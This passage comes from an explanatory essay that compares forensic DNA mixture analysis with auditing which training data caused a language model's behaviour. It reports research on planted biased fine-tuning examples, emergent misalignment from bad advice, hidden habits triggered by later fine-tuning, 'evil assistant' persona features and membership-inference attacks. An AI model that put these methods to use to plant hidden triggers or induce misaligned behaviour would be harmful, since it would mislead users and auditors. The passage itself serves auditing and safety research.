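Repeat tests also can't correct an error that affects all of them. If stray DNA enters a sample before the laboratory divides it, every test may detect it. In the "Phantom of Heilbronn" case, swabs contaminated during manufacture led police in Germany and Austria to wrongly link 40 crime scenes. Repeated training runs have the same weakness. If the program that grades the model's answers is faulty, for example, ten runs could all support the same wrong conclusion.

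### How many training runs does a small effect need?

Changing the order of the training data can greatly change how important an example seems. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) compared two handwritten-digit training runs that differed only in the order of two images. One image received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the leave-one-out effect itself is highly sensitive to randomness in retraining.

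Suppose a dataset raises harmful compliance by 1 percentage point, and the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. If an auditor trains one model with the dataset and one without it, the difference between their rates has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The dataset will appear to have no effect or to reduce harmful compliance about 24% of the time, which is similar to drop-out. A dataset with no effect will appear to add at least 1 point just as often, which is similar to drop-in.

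More runs reduce the uncertainty. With $k$ runs of each kind and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$. For an effect of size $\delta$ to be two standard errors from zero, the auditor needs

$$k = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For an effect of 1 point, that means eight runs with the dataset and eight without it. Even then, an auditor who used two standard errors as the cut-off would miss the effect half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the cut-off as above it. The table shows how many runs it takes to miss the effect less often, again with a standard deviation of 1 point.

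| Size of the effect | Runs of each kind for two standard errors | Runs of each kind to detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 | 4 |
| 1 point | 8 | 16 |
| 0.5 points | 32 | 65 |

These figures hold only if the auditor measures each model's rate perfectly. If a model complies with about 20% of harmful requests and the auditor tests it on a random sample of 1,000, the measured rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. With this error included, detecting a 1-point effect takes about 21 runs of each kind instead of eight. With 10,000 requests per model, ten would be enough. Testing on more requests is usually much cheaper than training more models, so the auditor should reduce this error first. If there are several sources to test, the regression designs described earlier would also save runs.

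The auditor could instead use the same seed for every run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that fixing the starting weights and the order of the data removes the variation between runs, but the resulting scores describe only that one run. With another seed, different data might rank highest.

### Effects that appear only in some runs

Two training examples can have the same average effect on accuracy but differ in how often they have any effect. Panda and colleagues imagine one example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1%, and another whose removal raises it by 1%, but only one time in ten. A developer who plans to retrain once is more likely to benefit from removing the first, while one who plans to train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

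A harmful dataset could behave like the second example. Suppose it raises harmful compliance from 2% to 20% in one run out of ten and has no effect in the others. Its average effect is 1.8 percentage points, but an auditor who trains a single model on it will usually find nothing wrong. The auditor would need 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing the increase at least once.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a random draw and estimate how removing data changes the whole distribution of results. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A score based on averages would have understated the second point's importance. They also identified images of handwritten digits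 whose removal would mainly affect the variation between runs, and confirmed this by retraining.

Panda and colleagues instead define influence by how easily someone could tell from a model's results whether the data was in the mixture. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of concluding that the data was missing when it was present, and $\beta$ the probability of concluding that it was present when it was missing. Their measure is

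$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the results with and without the data follow normal curves of equal width, $\mu$ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The 1-point effect in the earlier example has a $\mu$ of 1 in size. With one run and a 5% limit on the first kind of error, an auditor would make the second kind about 74% of the time.

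Measuring $\mu$ directly could take hundreds of training runs, so Panda and colleagues estimate it from a single run. At each of 100 checkpoints, they compare the gradient of a test question with the gradients of random batches of training data, some with the suspect examples and some without.

In a test of the method, researchers planted 50 examples biased against Joe Biden in the fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 60% of the planted examples, compared with 44% for a method that uses only averages. The scores also varied much less across three seeds in the experiments on planted bias.

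But checkpoints from one run share the same history, so they can't fully replace separate runs. The method also tries many cut-offs and keeps the one with the largest $\mu$, so even harmless data will usually get a nonzero score. An auditor would need scores from datasets known to be harmless for comparison.

### A small source can have a large effect

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on three datasets of bad advice, one each about cars, careers and education, with 5,900 examples per dataset. All three caused emergent misalignment. They scored the examples with influence methods, including EK-FAC, and retrained on selected parts of the data. For each selection, they trained 12 models with different seeds or data orders and asked each model 44 questions ten times.

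Training on one selection of 5% of the bad examples, about 295 of them, produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while another selection of the same size produced them only 20% of the time. Training on all the career advice gave a rate of about 45%. Removing a random 20% of that dataset barely changed the rate, but removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

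These differences are larger than the error from sampling answers would explain. With 440 answers per model, that error is about 2.4 percentage points for one model and 0.7 for an average over 12 models.

The number of training steps also matters. Training on 1% of the data had little effect when the model saw each example once. When the researchers repeated the examples to keep the total number of steps the same, the most influential 1%, about 59 examples, produced most of the misalignment. An auditor should therefore find out how many times the developer repeated a small dataset.

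An auditor who ignored every dataset that made up less than 5% of the mixture could miss one capable of causing severe misalignment. But the models in these small-selection tests were trained only on bad advice, so the results don't show what 295 examples of it would do among thousands of ordinary ones.

The influence scores were fairly stable between seeds, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice dataset, and some were negative for the other two datasets. Using a substitute model may therefore distort the ranking more than changing the seed does.

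### Traces can fade while the effect remains

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave a trace that an auditor can read without the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations on unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change over the first few tokens. They converted this average into words, which for a model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Adding the average change to a model's activations also made it write text similar to its training data.

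An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the results identified it for 39%.

The trace faded quickly when the researchers mixed in ordinary web text. They started with 40,000 documents promoting a false claim, such as incorrect advice on baking cakes, and added up to 80,000 web passages. Adding one passage for every ten documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal numbers of passages and documents, the agents' average grades never rose above the level for identifying the general subject.

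The models' acceptance of the false claims was more persistent. It fell noticeably in Llama 3.2 1B but much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma3 1B. A dataset can therefore supply half the fine-tuning examples and have a lasting effect without leaving a trace that this method can identify. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When every example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring that subject, but this stops working once the data is more varied. They found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects.

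### More questions cannot replace more runs

An auditor can measure a model's rate of harmful answers almost exactly by asking it enough questions. However, the answers don't show how training with another seed would have turned out, and finding that out requires another training run.

Drop-out also means something different in training. An allele that drops out of a DNA profile is still part of the person's genotype, so another test may detect it, but if a dataset happens to have no effect in one training run, further tests of that model can't find an effect.

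The auditor therefore has to decide whether the question is about one model or about the training process. A developer who plans to retrain without a dataset needs to know its average effect over many seeds, and perhaps the risk of an unusually bad run. Someone harmed by a model already in use needs to know what the dataset did in that run. Retraining without the dataset but with the same seed comes closest to answering this. However, removing the dataset also changes the batching and order of the remaining examples, so part of the difference between the two models may still be due to chance.

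## What if several sources can produce the same behaviour?

Training datasets overlap much as people in a DNA mixture can share alleles, especially when developers use the same material at more than one stage. If the victim and a second person both have alleles 12 and 14 at some location, the second person adds no new peak there, so the victim's DNA can hide theirs. Shared alleles can also implicate someone who left no DNA, such as a close relative of a true contributor.

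### When a relative matches by accident

In the earlier worked example, the victim was 12,14, the chart had peaks for 12, 14 and 16, and about 7% of unrelated people could have been the second contributor. Suppose the real second contributor was 16,16, and the police test that person's brother instead. At any one location, full siblings have a one-in-four chance of inheriting the same two alleles, a one-in-two chance of sharing one and a one-in-four chance of sharing neither. The probability that the brother fits the peaks is therefore

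$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.4 + \tfrac14 \times 0.07 \approx 0.47,$$

where 0.4 is the probability that a random allele is 12, 14 or 16. Across twenty such locations, about one brother in four million would fit everywhere, compared with one unrelated person in 10²³.

Huffman and Moreno (2025), in *Assessing Adventitious Matches of Non-Donors Related to True Contributors*, tested how well STRmix distinguishes DNA donors from their close relatives at the FBI Laboratory. They prepared samples with DNA from one to five people and simulated 50 siblings and 50 children for each donor. STRmix correctly excluded most of these relatives, but some had likelihood ratios above a million, which US guidelines describe as "very strong support". The highest was about 3 × 10¹¹, for a simulated sibling. Only true donors had ratios above about 10¹⁵.

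Assuming too many contributors made these false matches worse. When Huffman and Moreno reanalysed 106 mixtures with one extra person, some relatives whom STRmix had previously excluded had ratios above 10,000 or even a million. With an extra contributor, the program could treat a relative's missing alleles as drop-out and the matching ones as hidden under the true donor's peaks. For unrelated people, the ratio only moved towards 1. Specifying a known contributor, such as the victim, weakened the false support in about 97% of the samples retested this way.

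Unrelated people can also share many alleles if their population has little genetic diversity. The usual measure of diversity at a location is the probability that two randomly chosen alleles differ, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the frequency of allele $i$. Five equally common alleles give a diversity of 0.8, and three give 0.67. Average diversity covered about the same range across the 83 human groups in *Decreased accuracy of forensic DNA mixture analysis* (Flores, Ho and colleagues, 2024).

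The researchers simulated DNA mixtures and counted how often the analysis wrongly included someone. This error rate was higher for groups with lower genetic diversity and reached 0.93% with six contributors. With three contributors, two of them already known, the rate was at least 1 in 100,000 for 36 of the groups. Using allele frequencies from the wrong group often raised it further. The simulations used only one semi-continuous method and treated everyone except the suspect as known, which makes the task easier than in much casework. In Live Science's *How forensic DNA analysis can falsely link people to crime scenes*, a forensic geneticist said that practitioners already understand and allow for these problems.

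Datasets written by the same language model may be hard to tell apart for a similar reason. They can differ in subject but share that model's habits.

### Removing the examples that match

Rosser and Lee expected each habit that Olmo 3 acquired during fine-tuning to come from a small part of the fine-tuning data. They took the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the supervised data for Olmo 3's reasoning version. To save compute, they used LoRA instead of training all the weights.

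They chose seven behaviours that became more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- mentioning ethical theories such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

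The researchers ranked all the examples for each behaviour using the same four methods that had worked, to varying degrees, in their finance test. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and compared it with a model trained after the same number of examples had been removed at random. For most behaviours, targeted removal was no better than random removal.

Removing the top 2,500 examples did not make the model tell users that their feelings were valid any less often. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". One method seemed to reduce mentions of ethical theories, but that training run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant. In another test, the researchers removed more and more examples that a language model had linked to presenting both sides. The model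 then presented both sides less often, but the decline was no faster than when they removed examples at random.

Refusal was the exception, because it fell when the researchers removed the examples ranked highest by the reader or the probe. To check the cause, they fine-tuned a model only on coding problems, and it refused no more often than before. When they added the top 25% of the refusal examples to the coding problems, refusals returned.

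Training on coding problems alone nevertheless produced most of the other behaviours, including politically liberal answers and presenting both sides. Bold type and validating feelings also appeared, but less strongly. So an auditor who checked only whether a dataset alone could produce one of these behaviours would find that the coding data could, although it contains little about politics or feelings.

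In another test, the researchers kept the training examples but deleted every bold marker from them. The model still used bold type in just as many answers. The examples still had other structured formatting, such as headings and lists, which may have been enough to encourage bold type.

### Did fine-tuning teach the behaviour or bring it out?

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may *teach* the behaviours through weak signals spread across nearly all the data, so removing any one tenth makes little difference. Alternatively, the model may already be able to play an assistant with these habits, and fine-tuning may only *elicit* them.

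Elicitation fits a more general theory that Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant.

To look for signs of elicitation, Rosser and Lee tested the model before fine-tuning. It often went off topic, and only 14.5% of its answers were usable as an assistant's, compared with 49% after their fine-tuning. They therefore began its reasoning with "Okay," to keep it on task, or counted only the usable answers. Both changes brought its behaviour closer to that of the fine-tuned model. They also cut off answers from the published Olmo 3 reasoning model just before a behaviour appeared, and had both the published model and the mid-trained one continue them. In this test, the mid-trained model already showed most of the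 behaviours, but not refusal or validating feelings.

| Behaviour | Did targeted removal beat random removal? | Did coding data alone produce it? | Did keeping the earlier model on task close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | No | Partly at most |
| Validating feelings | No | Yes, but less strongly | Partly |
| Bold type | No | Yes, but less strongly | Partly |
| The other four | Mostly no | Yes | Mostly or entirely |

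The refusal results suggest that the model learned to refuse from a fairly identifiable set of fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning seems more likely to have elicited the four other behaviours than to have taught them. Validating feelings is harder to explain, since fine-tuning seems to have taught it, yet removing the highest-ranked examples had no effect. This is some evidence that the model learned it from many examples spread across the data, though the methods may have ranked the wrong examples.

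The elicited habits could plausibly come from mid-training. According to Ettinger and colleagues, 1.1% of Olmo 3's mid-training tokens come from Tulu 3, an earlier collection of fine-tuning data, and about 6.5% come from five collections of model-written reasoning. Rosser and Lee note that the developers also adapted Tulu 3 for the later fine-tuning data. Removing Tulu 3 material from one stage may therefore leave similar examples in the other.

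To test this, the researchers repeated some experiments with the model from before mid-training. It could barely act as an assistant and needed four times as much fine-tuning, but then showed mostly the same behaviours. Removing examples worked somewhat better than it had with the mid-trained model, especially for validating feelings, and coding data alone was a weaker substitute for the full mixture. Both results suggest that mid-training had made the behaviours easier to bring out. But targeted removal was still less effective than the researchers expected, so mid-training is probably not the whole explanation.

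The small scale of the fine-tuning limits what these experiments can show about the real Olmo 3. The published model gives usable answers 98% of the time, twice as often as Rosser and Lee's version. Training a few added weights on 1% of the data may also be more likely to bring out existing behaviours than to teach new ones. Full fine-tuning could give particular examples more influence, and the researchers say confirming their explanation would take further work.

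A 2026 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team provides related evidence from Gemini, a much larger model. It reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team cautions against applying this finding to other models.

Changing the answers in training examples may have a large effect even when removing the examples has little. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to select fine-tuning examples, usually 2.5% of the data, then deleted them, gave them extra weight or rewrote their answers. In a test of refusal, a model trained on the original data had a safety score of 0.84 on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Deleting the examples predicted to most encourage refusal lowered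 the score only to 0.83. Rewriting their answers to comply lowered it to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for rewriting random examples. Influence scores can therefore help identify which examples to change. But rewriting tests what the prompts could teach with different answers, so it doesn't show what the original examples taught.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a more direct way to distinguish teaching from elicitation, which is to estimate from training logs how many bits of generally useful information fine-tuning adds to a model's weights. Eliciting an existing ability should add few bits for a large improvement, and each further example should add less. Teaching a new ability should add many bits, and the amount per example may rise for a while. The paper develops these patterns with toy models. In a real audit, the measure could indicate whether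 to search earlier training stages, but it would not identify a source there.

### One dataset can trigger what another taught

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created a case that clearly separates teaching a behaviour from triggering it. They wrote 1,000 documents about each of three fictional characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They trained two models on the documents, mixed with ordinary web text, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers that showed only one of the habits. They then measured how often the other habit appeared.

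| Training | Answers showing the other habit |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 0% |
| Later fine-tuning only | 0% |
| Documents, then later fine-tuning | 23% to 93% |

Both sources were necessary. The documents linked the two habits, and the fine-tuning brought them out. An auditor who tested the model before and after fine-tuning would see the friendship advice appear and might blame the fine-tuning dataset of harmless science explanations. Removing that dataset would stop the advice for the moment, but the link would remain. Even without fine-tuning, instructing the model to show the first habit brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers.

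The trigger had to be fairly specific. When the researchers fine-tuned one of the models on a similar habit that the documents didn't describe, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the hidden habit appeared in at most 10% of answers. With the matching habit, it appeared in 49% to 93%. By contrast, Rosser and Lee found that ordinary coding data was enough to bring out general assistant habits.

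A hidden habit can also depend on a chain of documents. Hahm and colleagues added a second set of documents that linked discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers. No document mentioned both whisky and that style, so a search for training documents that connect the two would find none, and neither set contains the whole connection.

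These were invented characters and small, deliberately constructed datasets. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens in realistic pretraining mixtures.

### Tracing a persona to pretraining text

Emergent misalignment may be a natural case of triggering. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) began with the theory that models learn features during pretraining that represent bad characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they tried to find out what kind of text the features come from.

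Researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmful medical, legal or security answers, and trained others on good answers in the same fields. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were more active in the misaligned models, then added selected features to the activations of the well-behaved models. About one in five of these features caused misaligned answers. The strongest, which is normally active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, caused them 62% of the time in Gemma 3 27B, compared with at most 35% when that model was fine-tuned on bad advice.

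Next, they ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated these features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. But the documents came from the public Olmo 3 data, which was a stand-in for the private pretraining data of the models, which were versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether any particular document had been in a model's training data.

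Even with the right data, a high activation on a document wouldn't prove that the model learned the feature from it. If a model already has a feature for villains, that feature will activate on any story about a villain, including one that wasn't in the model's training data.

Fine-tuning on human-written text from the documents, arranged as answers to questions, produced at most 4.6% misaligned responses, and in that case 32% of responses were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.8%, with only 5% of responses incoherent. Similar material based on random documents usually had a weaker effect. The documents' subject therefore matters, but so does the format or the model-written style.

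Vetter and colleagues suggest that the new questions and answers may attach an existing character to the assistant's role. The failure of the human-written text doesn't count strongly against this theory, because a document could help form a character during pretraining but be unable to change a finished assistant. Testing this would require pretraining models with and without such documents, which the researchers lacked the resources to do.

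### When the contributions cannot be separated

Suppose every available model was trained on both dataset A and dataset B or on neither, and harmful compliance is 20% with both and 2% without them. In the regression from the retraining experiments, $z_A$ and $z_B$ are then always equal, so

$$\beta_A z_A + \beta_B z_B = (\beta_A + \beta_B) z_A.$$

The data shows that the two coefficients add up to 18 percentage points, but not how much each contributes. Values of 18 and 0, 9 and 9, or 20 and −2 fit equally well. Training more models on the same two mixtures would make the estimate of the total more precise, but it wouldn't separate the effect of A from that of B.

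Reused data creates a similar problem for methods that examine only the finished model. If the same example appears in mid-training and fine-tuning, both copies produce the same activations and gradients in that model, so these methods will give them the same score, even though one copy may have taught the behaviour and the other merely triggered it.

Measuring more behaviours can help when the sources have similar but not identical effects. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested each model for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Some models had nearly the same overall rate of misalignment but quite different patterns across the eight behaviours. An auditor could use such patterns to tell two suspected datasets apart. However, they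 fine-tuned each model separately on each dataset, with a single seed, so the patterns might vary by chance or change when the datasets are part of a mixture.

An experiment can separate the effects of an earlier and a later source only if it varies both. The table shows how much harmful compliance an auditor would expect under each of three explanations.

| Training includes | Later dataset taught it | Earlier source taught it, later dataset triggered it | Either source is enough |
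|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Earlier source only | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Later dataset only | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Developers usually have a model from before fine-tuning, trained only on the earlier source, and one from afterwards, trained on both. If harmful compliance rises from 2% to 20% between them, the auditor can rule out the explanation that either source alone is enough. But the later dataset could have taught the behaviour itself or triggered behaviour learned from the earlier source. To tell which, the auditor would need a model trained on the later dataset without the earlier source.

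If the suspected source is in the mid-training data, the developer could make this model by repeating mid-training without that source and then fine-tuning as before. If it is in the pretraining data, the developer would have to repeat nearly the whole process. Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint saved before mid-training, which takes less compute but removes everything the model learned in mid-training, not just what it learned from the suspected source.

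The auditor should also replace the later dataset with an unrelated one of similar size and format. If the behaviour still appears, as it did with the coding problems, the original dataset's particular content was not necessary.

When some cells are still intact, forensic scientists can test them separately, and *Probabilistic Genotyping of Single Cell Replicates from Mixtures Involving First-Degree Relatives* reports that this prevents the false inclusion of relatives. Auditors can't separate a trained model in this way. Unless the developer provides the missing model, auditors can report the two sources' combined effect but have no sound basis for dividing it between them.

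## Can the evidence against a dataset be stated as a likelihood ratio?

A likelihood ratio for a dataset would compare how probable a measured behaviour is if the model was trained on that dataset with how probable it is if the model was not. An auditor therefore needs to know how the behaviour would vary in each case. Datasets have no equivalent of the allele frequency tables used for DNA evidence, but the auditor can estimate this variation by training *reference models*, some with the dataset and some without it.

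### An invented example

Suppose a developer won't say whether it fine-tuned a model on dataset A, but an auditor knows the rest of the training recipe well enough to imitate it. Hypothesis $H_1$ is that the developer trained on A, and hypothesis $H_2$ is that it used the same recipe without A.

The auditor trains many reference models with dataset A and many without it, using different seeds, and measures how often each model complies with harmful requests. In this invented example, the models trained with A comply 12% of the time on average, and the others 6%. In both groups, the rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

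If the model under investigation complies $x$% of the time, the likelihood ratio is the height of the first curve at $x$ divided by the height of the second:

$$LR = \frac{e^{-(x-12)^2/18}}{e^{-(x-6)^2/18}} = e^{\frac{2}{3}(x-9)}$$

The 18 is twice the square of the standard deviation. The last column of the table assumes that, based on the other evidence alone, the odds that the developer used A are 1 to 9.

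| Observed rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the developer used A |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| 9% | 1 | 10% |
| 10% | 2 | 18% |
| 14% | 28 | 76% |

A rate of 10% is weak evidence because about one in eleven models trained without A would comply at least that often. Even a ratio of 28 counts only as "limited support" on the US forensic verbal scale that Butler and colleagues reproduce, which gives that label to anything from 2 to just under 100.

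The ratio is also sensitive to errors in the two curves. With ten reference models of each kind, each average has a standard error of about 1 point. If the estimated averages were 11% and 7%, the ratio for a rate of 14% would be 9 instead of 28, and if they were 13% and 5%, it would be 85. With the correct averages but a standard deviation of 4 points, the ratio would be 6.5. The auditor should therefore report a range. A normal curve also can't be exactly right, since it implies that about 2% of models trained without A would comply less than 0% of the time.

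### The rival explanation has to be specific

Suppose the developer replies that it used dataset B, which resembles A, and that reference models trained on B also average 12% with the same spread. The two curves are now identical, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever rate the auditor observes. This is a more extreme version of the textbook DNA example in which the alternative source was the suspect's brother.

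The auditor often won't know whether a developer who avoided A used something similar. If there is a 20% chance that the developer did, the denominator becomes 80% of the lower curve plus 20% of the upper one. The ratio for a rate of 14% then falls from 28 to 4.4. The ratio can't exceed 5 at any rate, because the denominator always includes a fifth of the numerator.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests for whether a particular example was in the training data often flagged examples that merely resembled that data. They describe an auditor who presents such a test in court, and an accused company that discredits it by showing how often it wrongly flags similar examples that were not in the training data. In their view, the tests can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorised, but not which of them the developer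 used.

A proposition can also leave details unspecified, such as A's share of the mixture. Suppose a small share would give an average rate of 7% and a large share 12%, and the two shares are equally probable. For an observed rate of 14%, averaging the two curves gives a likelihood ratio of 15, whereas choosing the share that fits best gives 28.

Forensic software uses both approaches. Petty and colleagues average over the possible proportions of DNA from each person. *Development and validation of open-source software for DNA mixture interpretation* (Manabe, Morimoto and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the number of contributors that best explains the peaks under each proposition, so the prosecution's explanation might involve three people and the defence's two. An auditor who chooses the best-fitting details should likewise do so for both propositions, since doing it only for $H_1$ would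 bias the ratio against the developer.

### Common misreadings

The prosecutor's fallacy, treating the likelihood ratio as the odds that the developer used a dataset, is as easy to commit with datasets as with DNA evidence. Suppose the developer used exactly one of 1,000 public datasets, each equally likely beforehand. A likelihood ratio of 28 in favour of dataset A would raise the probability that it was A from 0.1% to only about 3%.

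The auditor could avoid the fallacy by writing that a rate of 14% is about 28 times as probable if the developer trained on A as it would be if the developer used the same recipe without A.

Another mistake is to multiply ratios from tests that measure much the same thing. Suppose the auditor runs a second test of harmful compliance, with the same averages and spread, and the model again scores 14%. Multiplying the ratios gives 28 × 28, or about 790. But if the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 among reference models of the same kind, the correct combined ratio is about 41. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the probability that the developer used A is 82%, not the 99% implied by multiplying the ratios. To avoid this error, the auditor should run both tests on every reference model and calculate one ratio from the joint results.

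### There is no single true ratio

In their 2024 review for NIST, Butler and colleagues state that "there is no single, true likelihood ratio" for any given sample. Analysts assign a ratio using their own models and assumptions rather than measuring it as they would a weight. In the textbook example with the suspect's brother, the same peaks give different ratios under different assumptions. Assuming that the victim's DNA was present raises the ratio from 2,895 to 4,143, while allowing for a little shared ancestry in the population lowers it to 1,144.

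Similarly, a compliance rate of 14% has so far given ratios of 28, 15, 4.4 and 1. These ratios aren't equally good, and an auditor can help determine which are better by, for example, investigating whether developers commonly use datasets like B and training more reference models to check the shape of the curves.

The review also describes a disagreement about whether a decision-maker can use an expert's ratio. Some statisticians argue that decision-makers must form their own, because the ratio includes personal judgements. Others regard the expert's ratio as advice that a court can accept, adapt or reject. An auditor can partly satisfy both sides by publishing every reference model's score, so that a reader who disputes an assumption can recalculate the ratio.

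### Likelihood ratios for single examples

Machine-learning researchers already use reference models to test whether a single example was in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. LiRA follows the same steps as the invented example, but it measures the model's confidence $p$ in the right answer for the example being tested. It converts this confidence to $\log(p/(1-p))$, which roughly follows a normal curve. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge such tests by how many training examples they identify while wrongly flagging almost no others, because average accuracy can hide the fact that a test is never certain about any single example.

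The method works less well on language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models for each attack. Under typical training conditions, the AUC was always below 0.7 (chance is 0.5). For the largest model it was 0.553.

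For one model, 713 of the 1,000 examples with the strongest evidence of membership were in its training data. Half of the candidates were members, so a place in the top 1,000 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5 (713 ÷ 287). Many results for single examples could also flip with a different seed.

Having many reference models doesn't guarantee accurate error rates either. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) trained 256 image classifiers for each setting and treated each classifier in turn as the suspect, using the other 255 to set a threshold that should have falsely flagged 0.001% of images. For classifiers trained with standard precautions against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033%. If 10% of the candidate images had been in the training data, an average of 91% of flags would have been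 correct. If only 1% had been, the average would have been 67%.

### Adding up weak evidence over a dataset

Training even one reference model usually takes too much compute at pretraining scale. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that researchers therefore use simpler signals at that scale, such as the target model's loss on a text.

*Dataset inference* combines these weak signals over a whole dataset by comparing the model's scores on the suspect dataset with its scores on similar texts that the developer is known not to have used. Suppose training on a text improves its score by a tenth of a standard deviation. Comparing one text from each set would identify the trained-on text only about 53% of the time. With 1,000 texts in each set, the average difference would be 2.2 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

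But the calculation also magnifies any other difference between the sets. If the comparison texts were harder to predict by the same tenth of a standard deviation, the result would be the same even if the developer had trained on neither set.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found errors of this kind in practice. They tested three methods on 25 models, and 201 of 335 results were correct. In one experiment on OLMo 2, they used the test questions from three benchmarks as comparison data for the training questions. Dataset inference correctly detected that all three sizes of the model had trained on GSM8K's training questions, but it also flagged all three for the training questions of MMLU and DROP, which the developers had not used. A positive result was therefore as common when the developers hadn't used the questions as when they had,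 so the likelihood ratio was about 1. With better-matched texts from the Pile, a public pretraining dataset, the same method gave no false positives in 16 tests and missed four of 16 training sets.

An auditor without suitable comparison texts can generate artificial ones. When Zarzecki and colleagues tried this with 2,000 texts per dataset, only 12 of 32 results were correct, because the artificial texts were easy to tell apart from the real ones. A generator trained on far more data raised the number of correct results to 23. They conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace transparent records of the training data.

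Most of these tests report a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the developer didn't use the dataset. Unlike a likelihood ratio, a p-value doesn't depend on how probable the result would be if the developer did use it. Suppose compliance rates averaged 18% for models trained on dataset C and 6% for models trained without it, again with a standard deviation of 3 points. An observed rate of 12% would have a p-value of about 2%, which many researchers would count as evidence that the developer used C. But 12% is equally far from both averages, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

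### Can anyone know the false-positive rate?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better comparison data won't fully solve the problem. Estimating a test's false positive rate requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the data in question. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model with that data left out, and they don't know what else it was trained on.

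One substitute is text published after the developer stopped collecting data. It cannot have been used, but it mentions newer events and may differ in style. Another is to compare texts from just before and just after that date. These are more alike, but they only help with data published around then, and the developer may have collected that kind of data much earlier.

Unpublished drafts seem more promising, since an author could compare the published version with drafts that nobody else has seen. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text influences what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer might exclude the Harry Potter books but still train on reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia. The model would then assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo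 Osborne, even though it wasn't trained on the books.

This argument is strong against outsiders testing a commercial model but weaker against a developer that can repeat its own fine-tuning with and without a dataset, because the developer can use those reference models to observe directly what happens when the dataset is missing.

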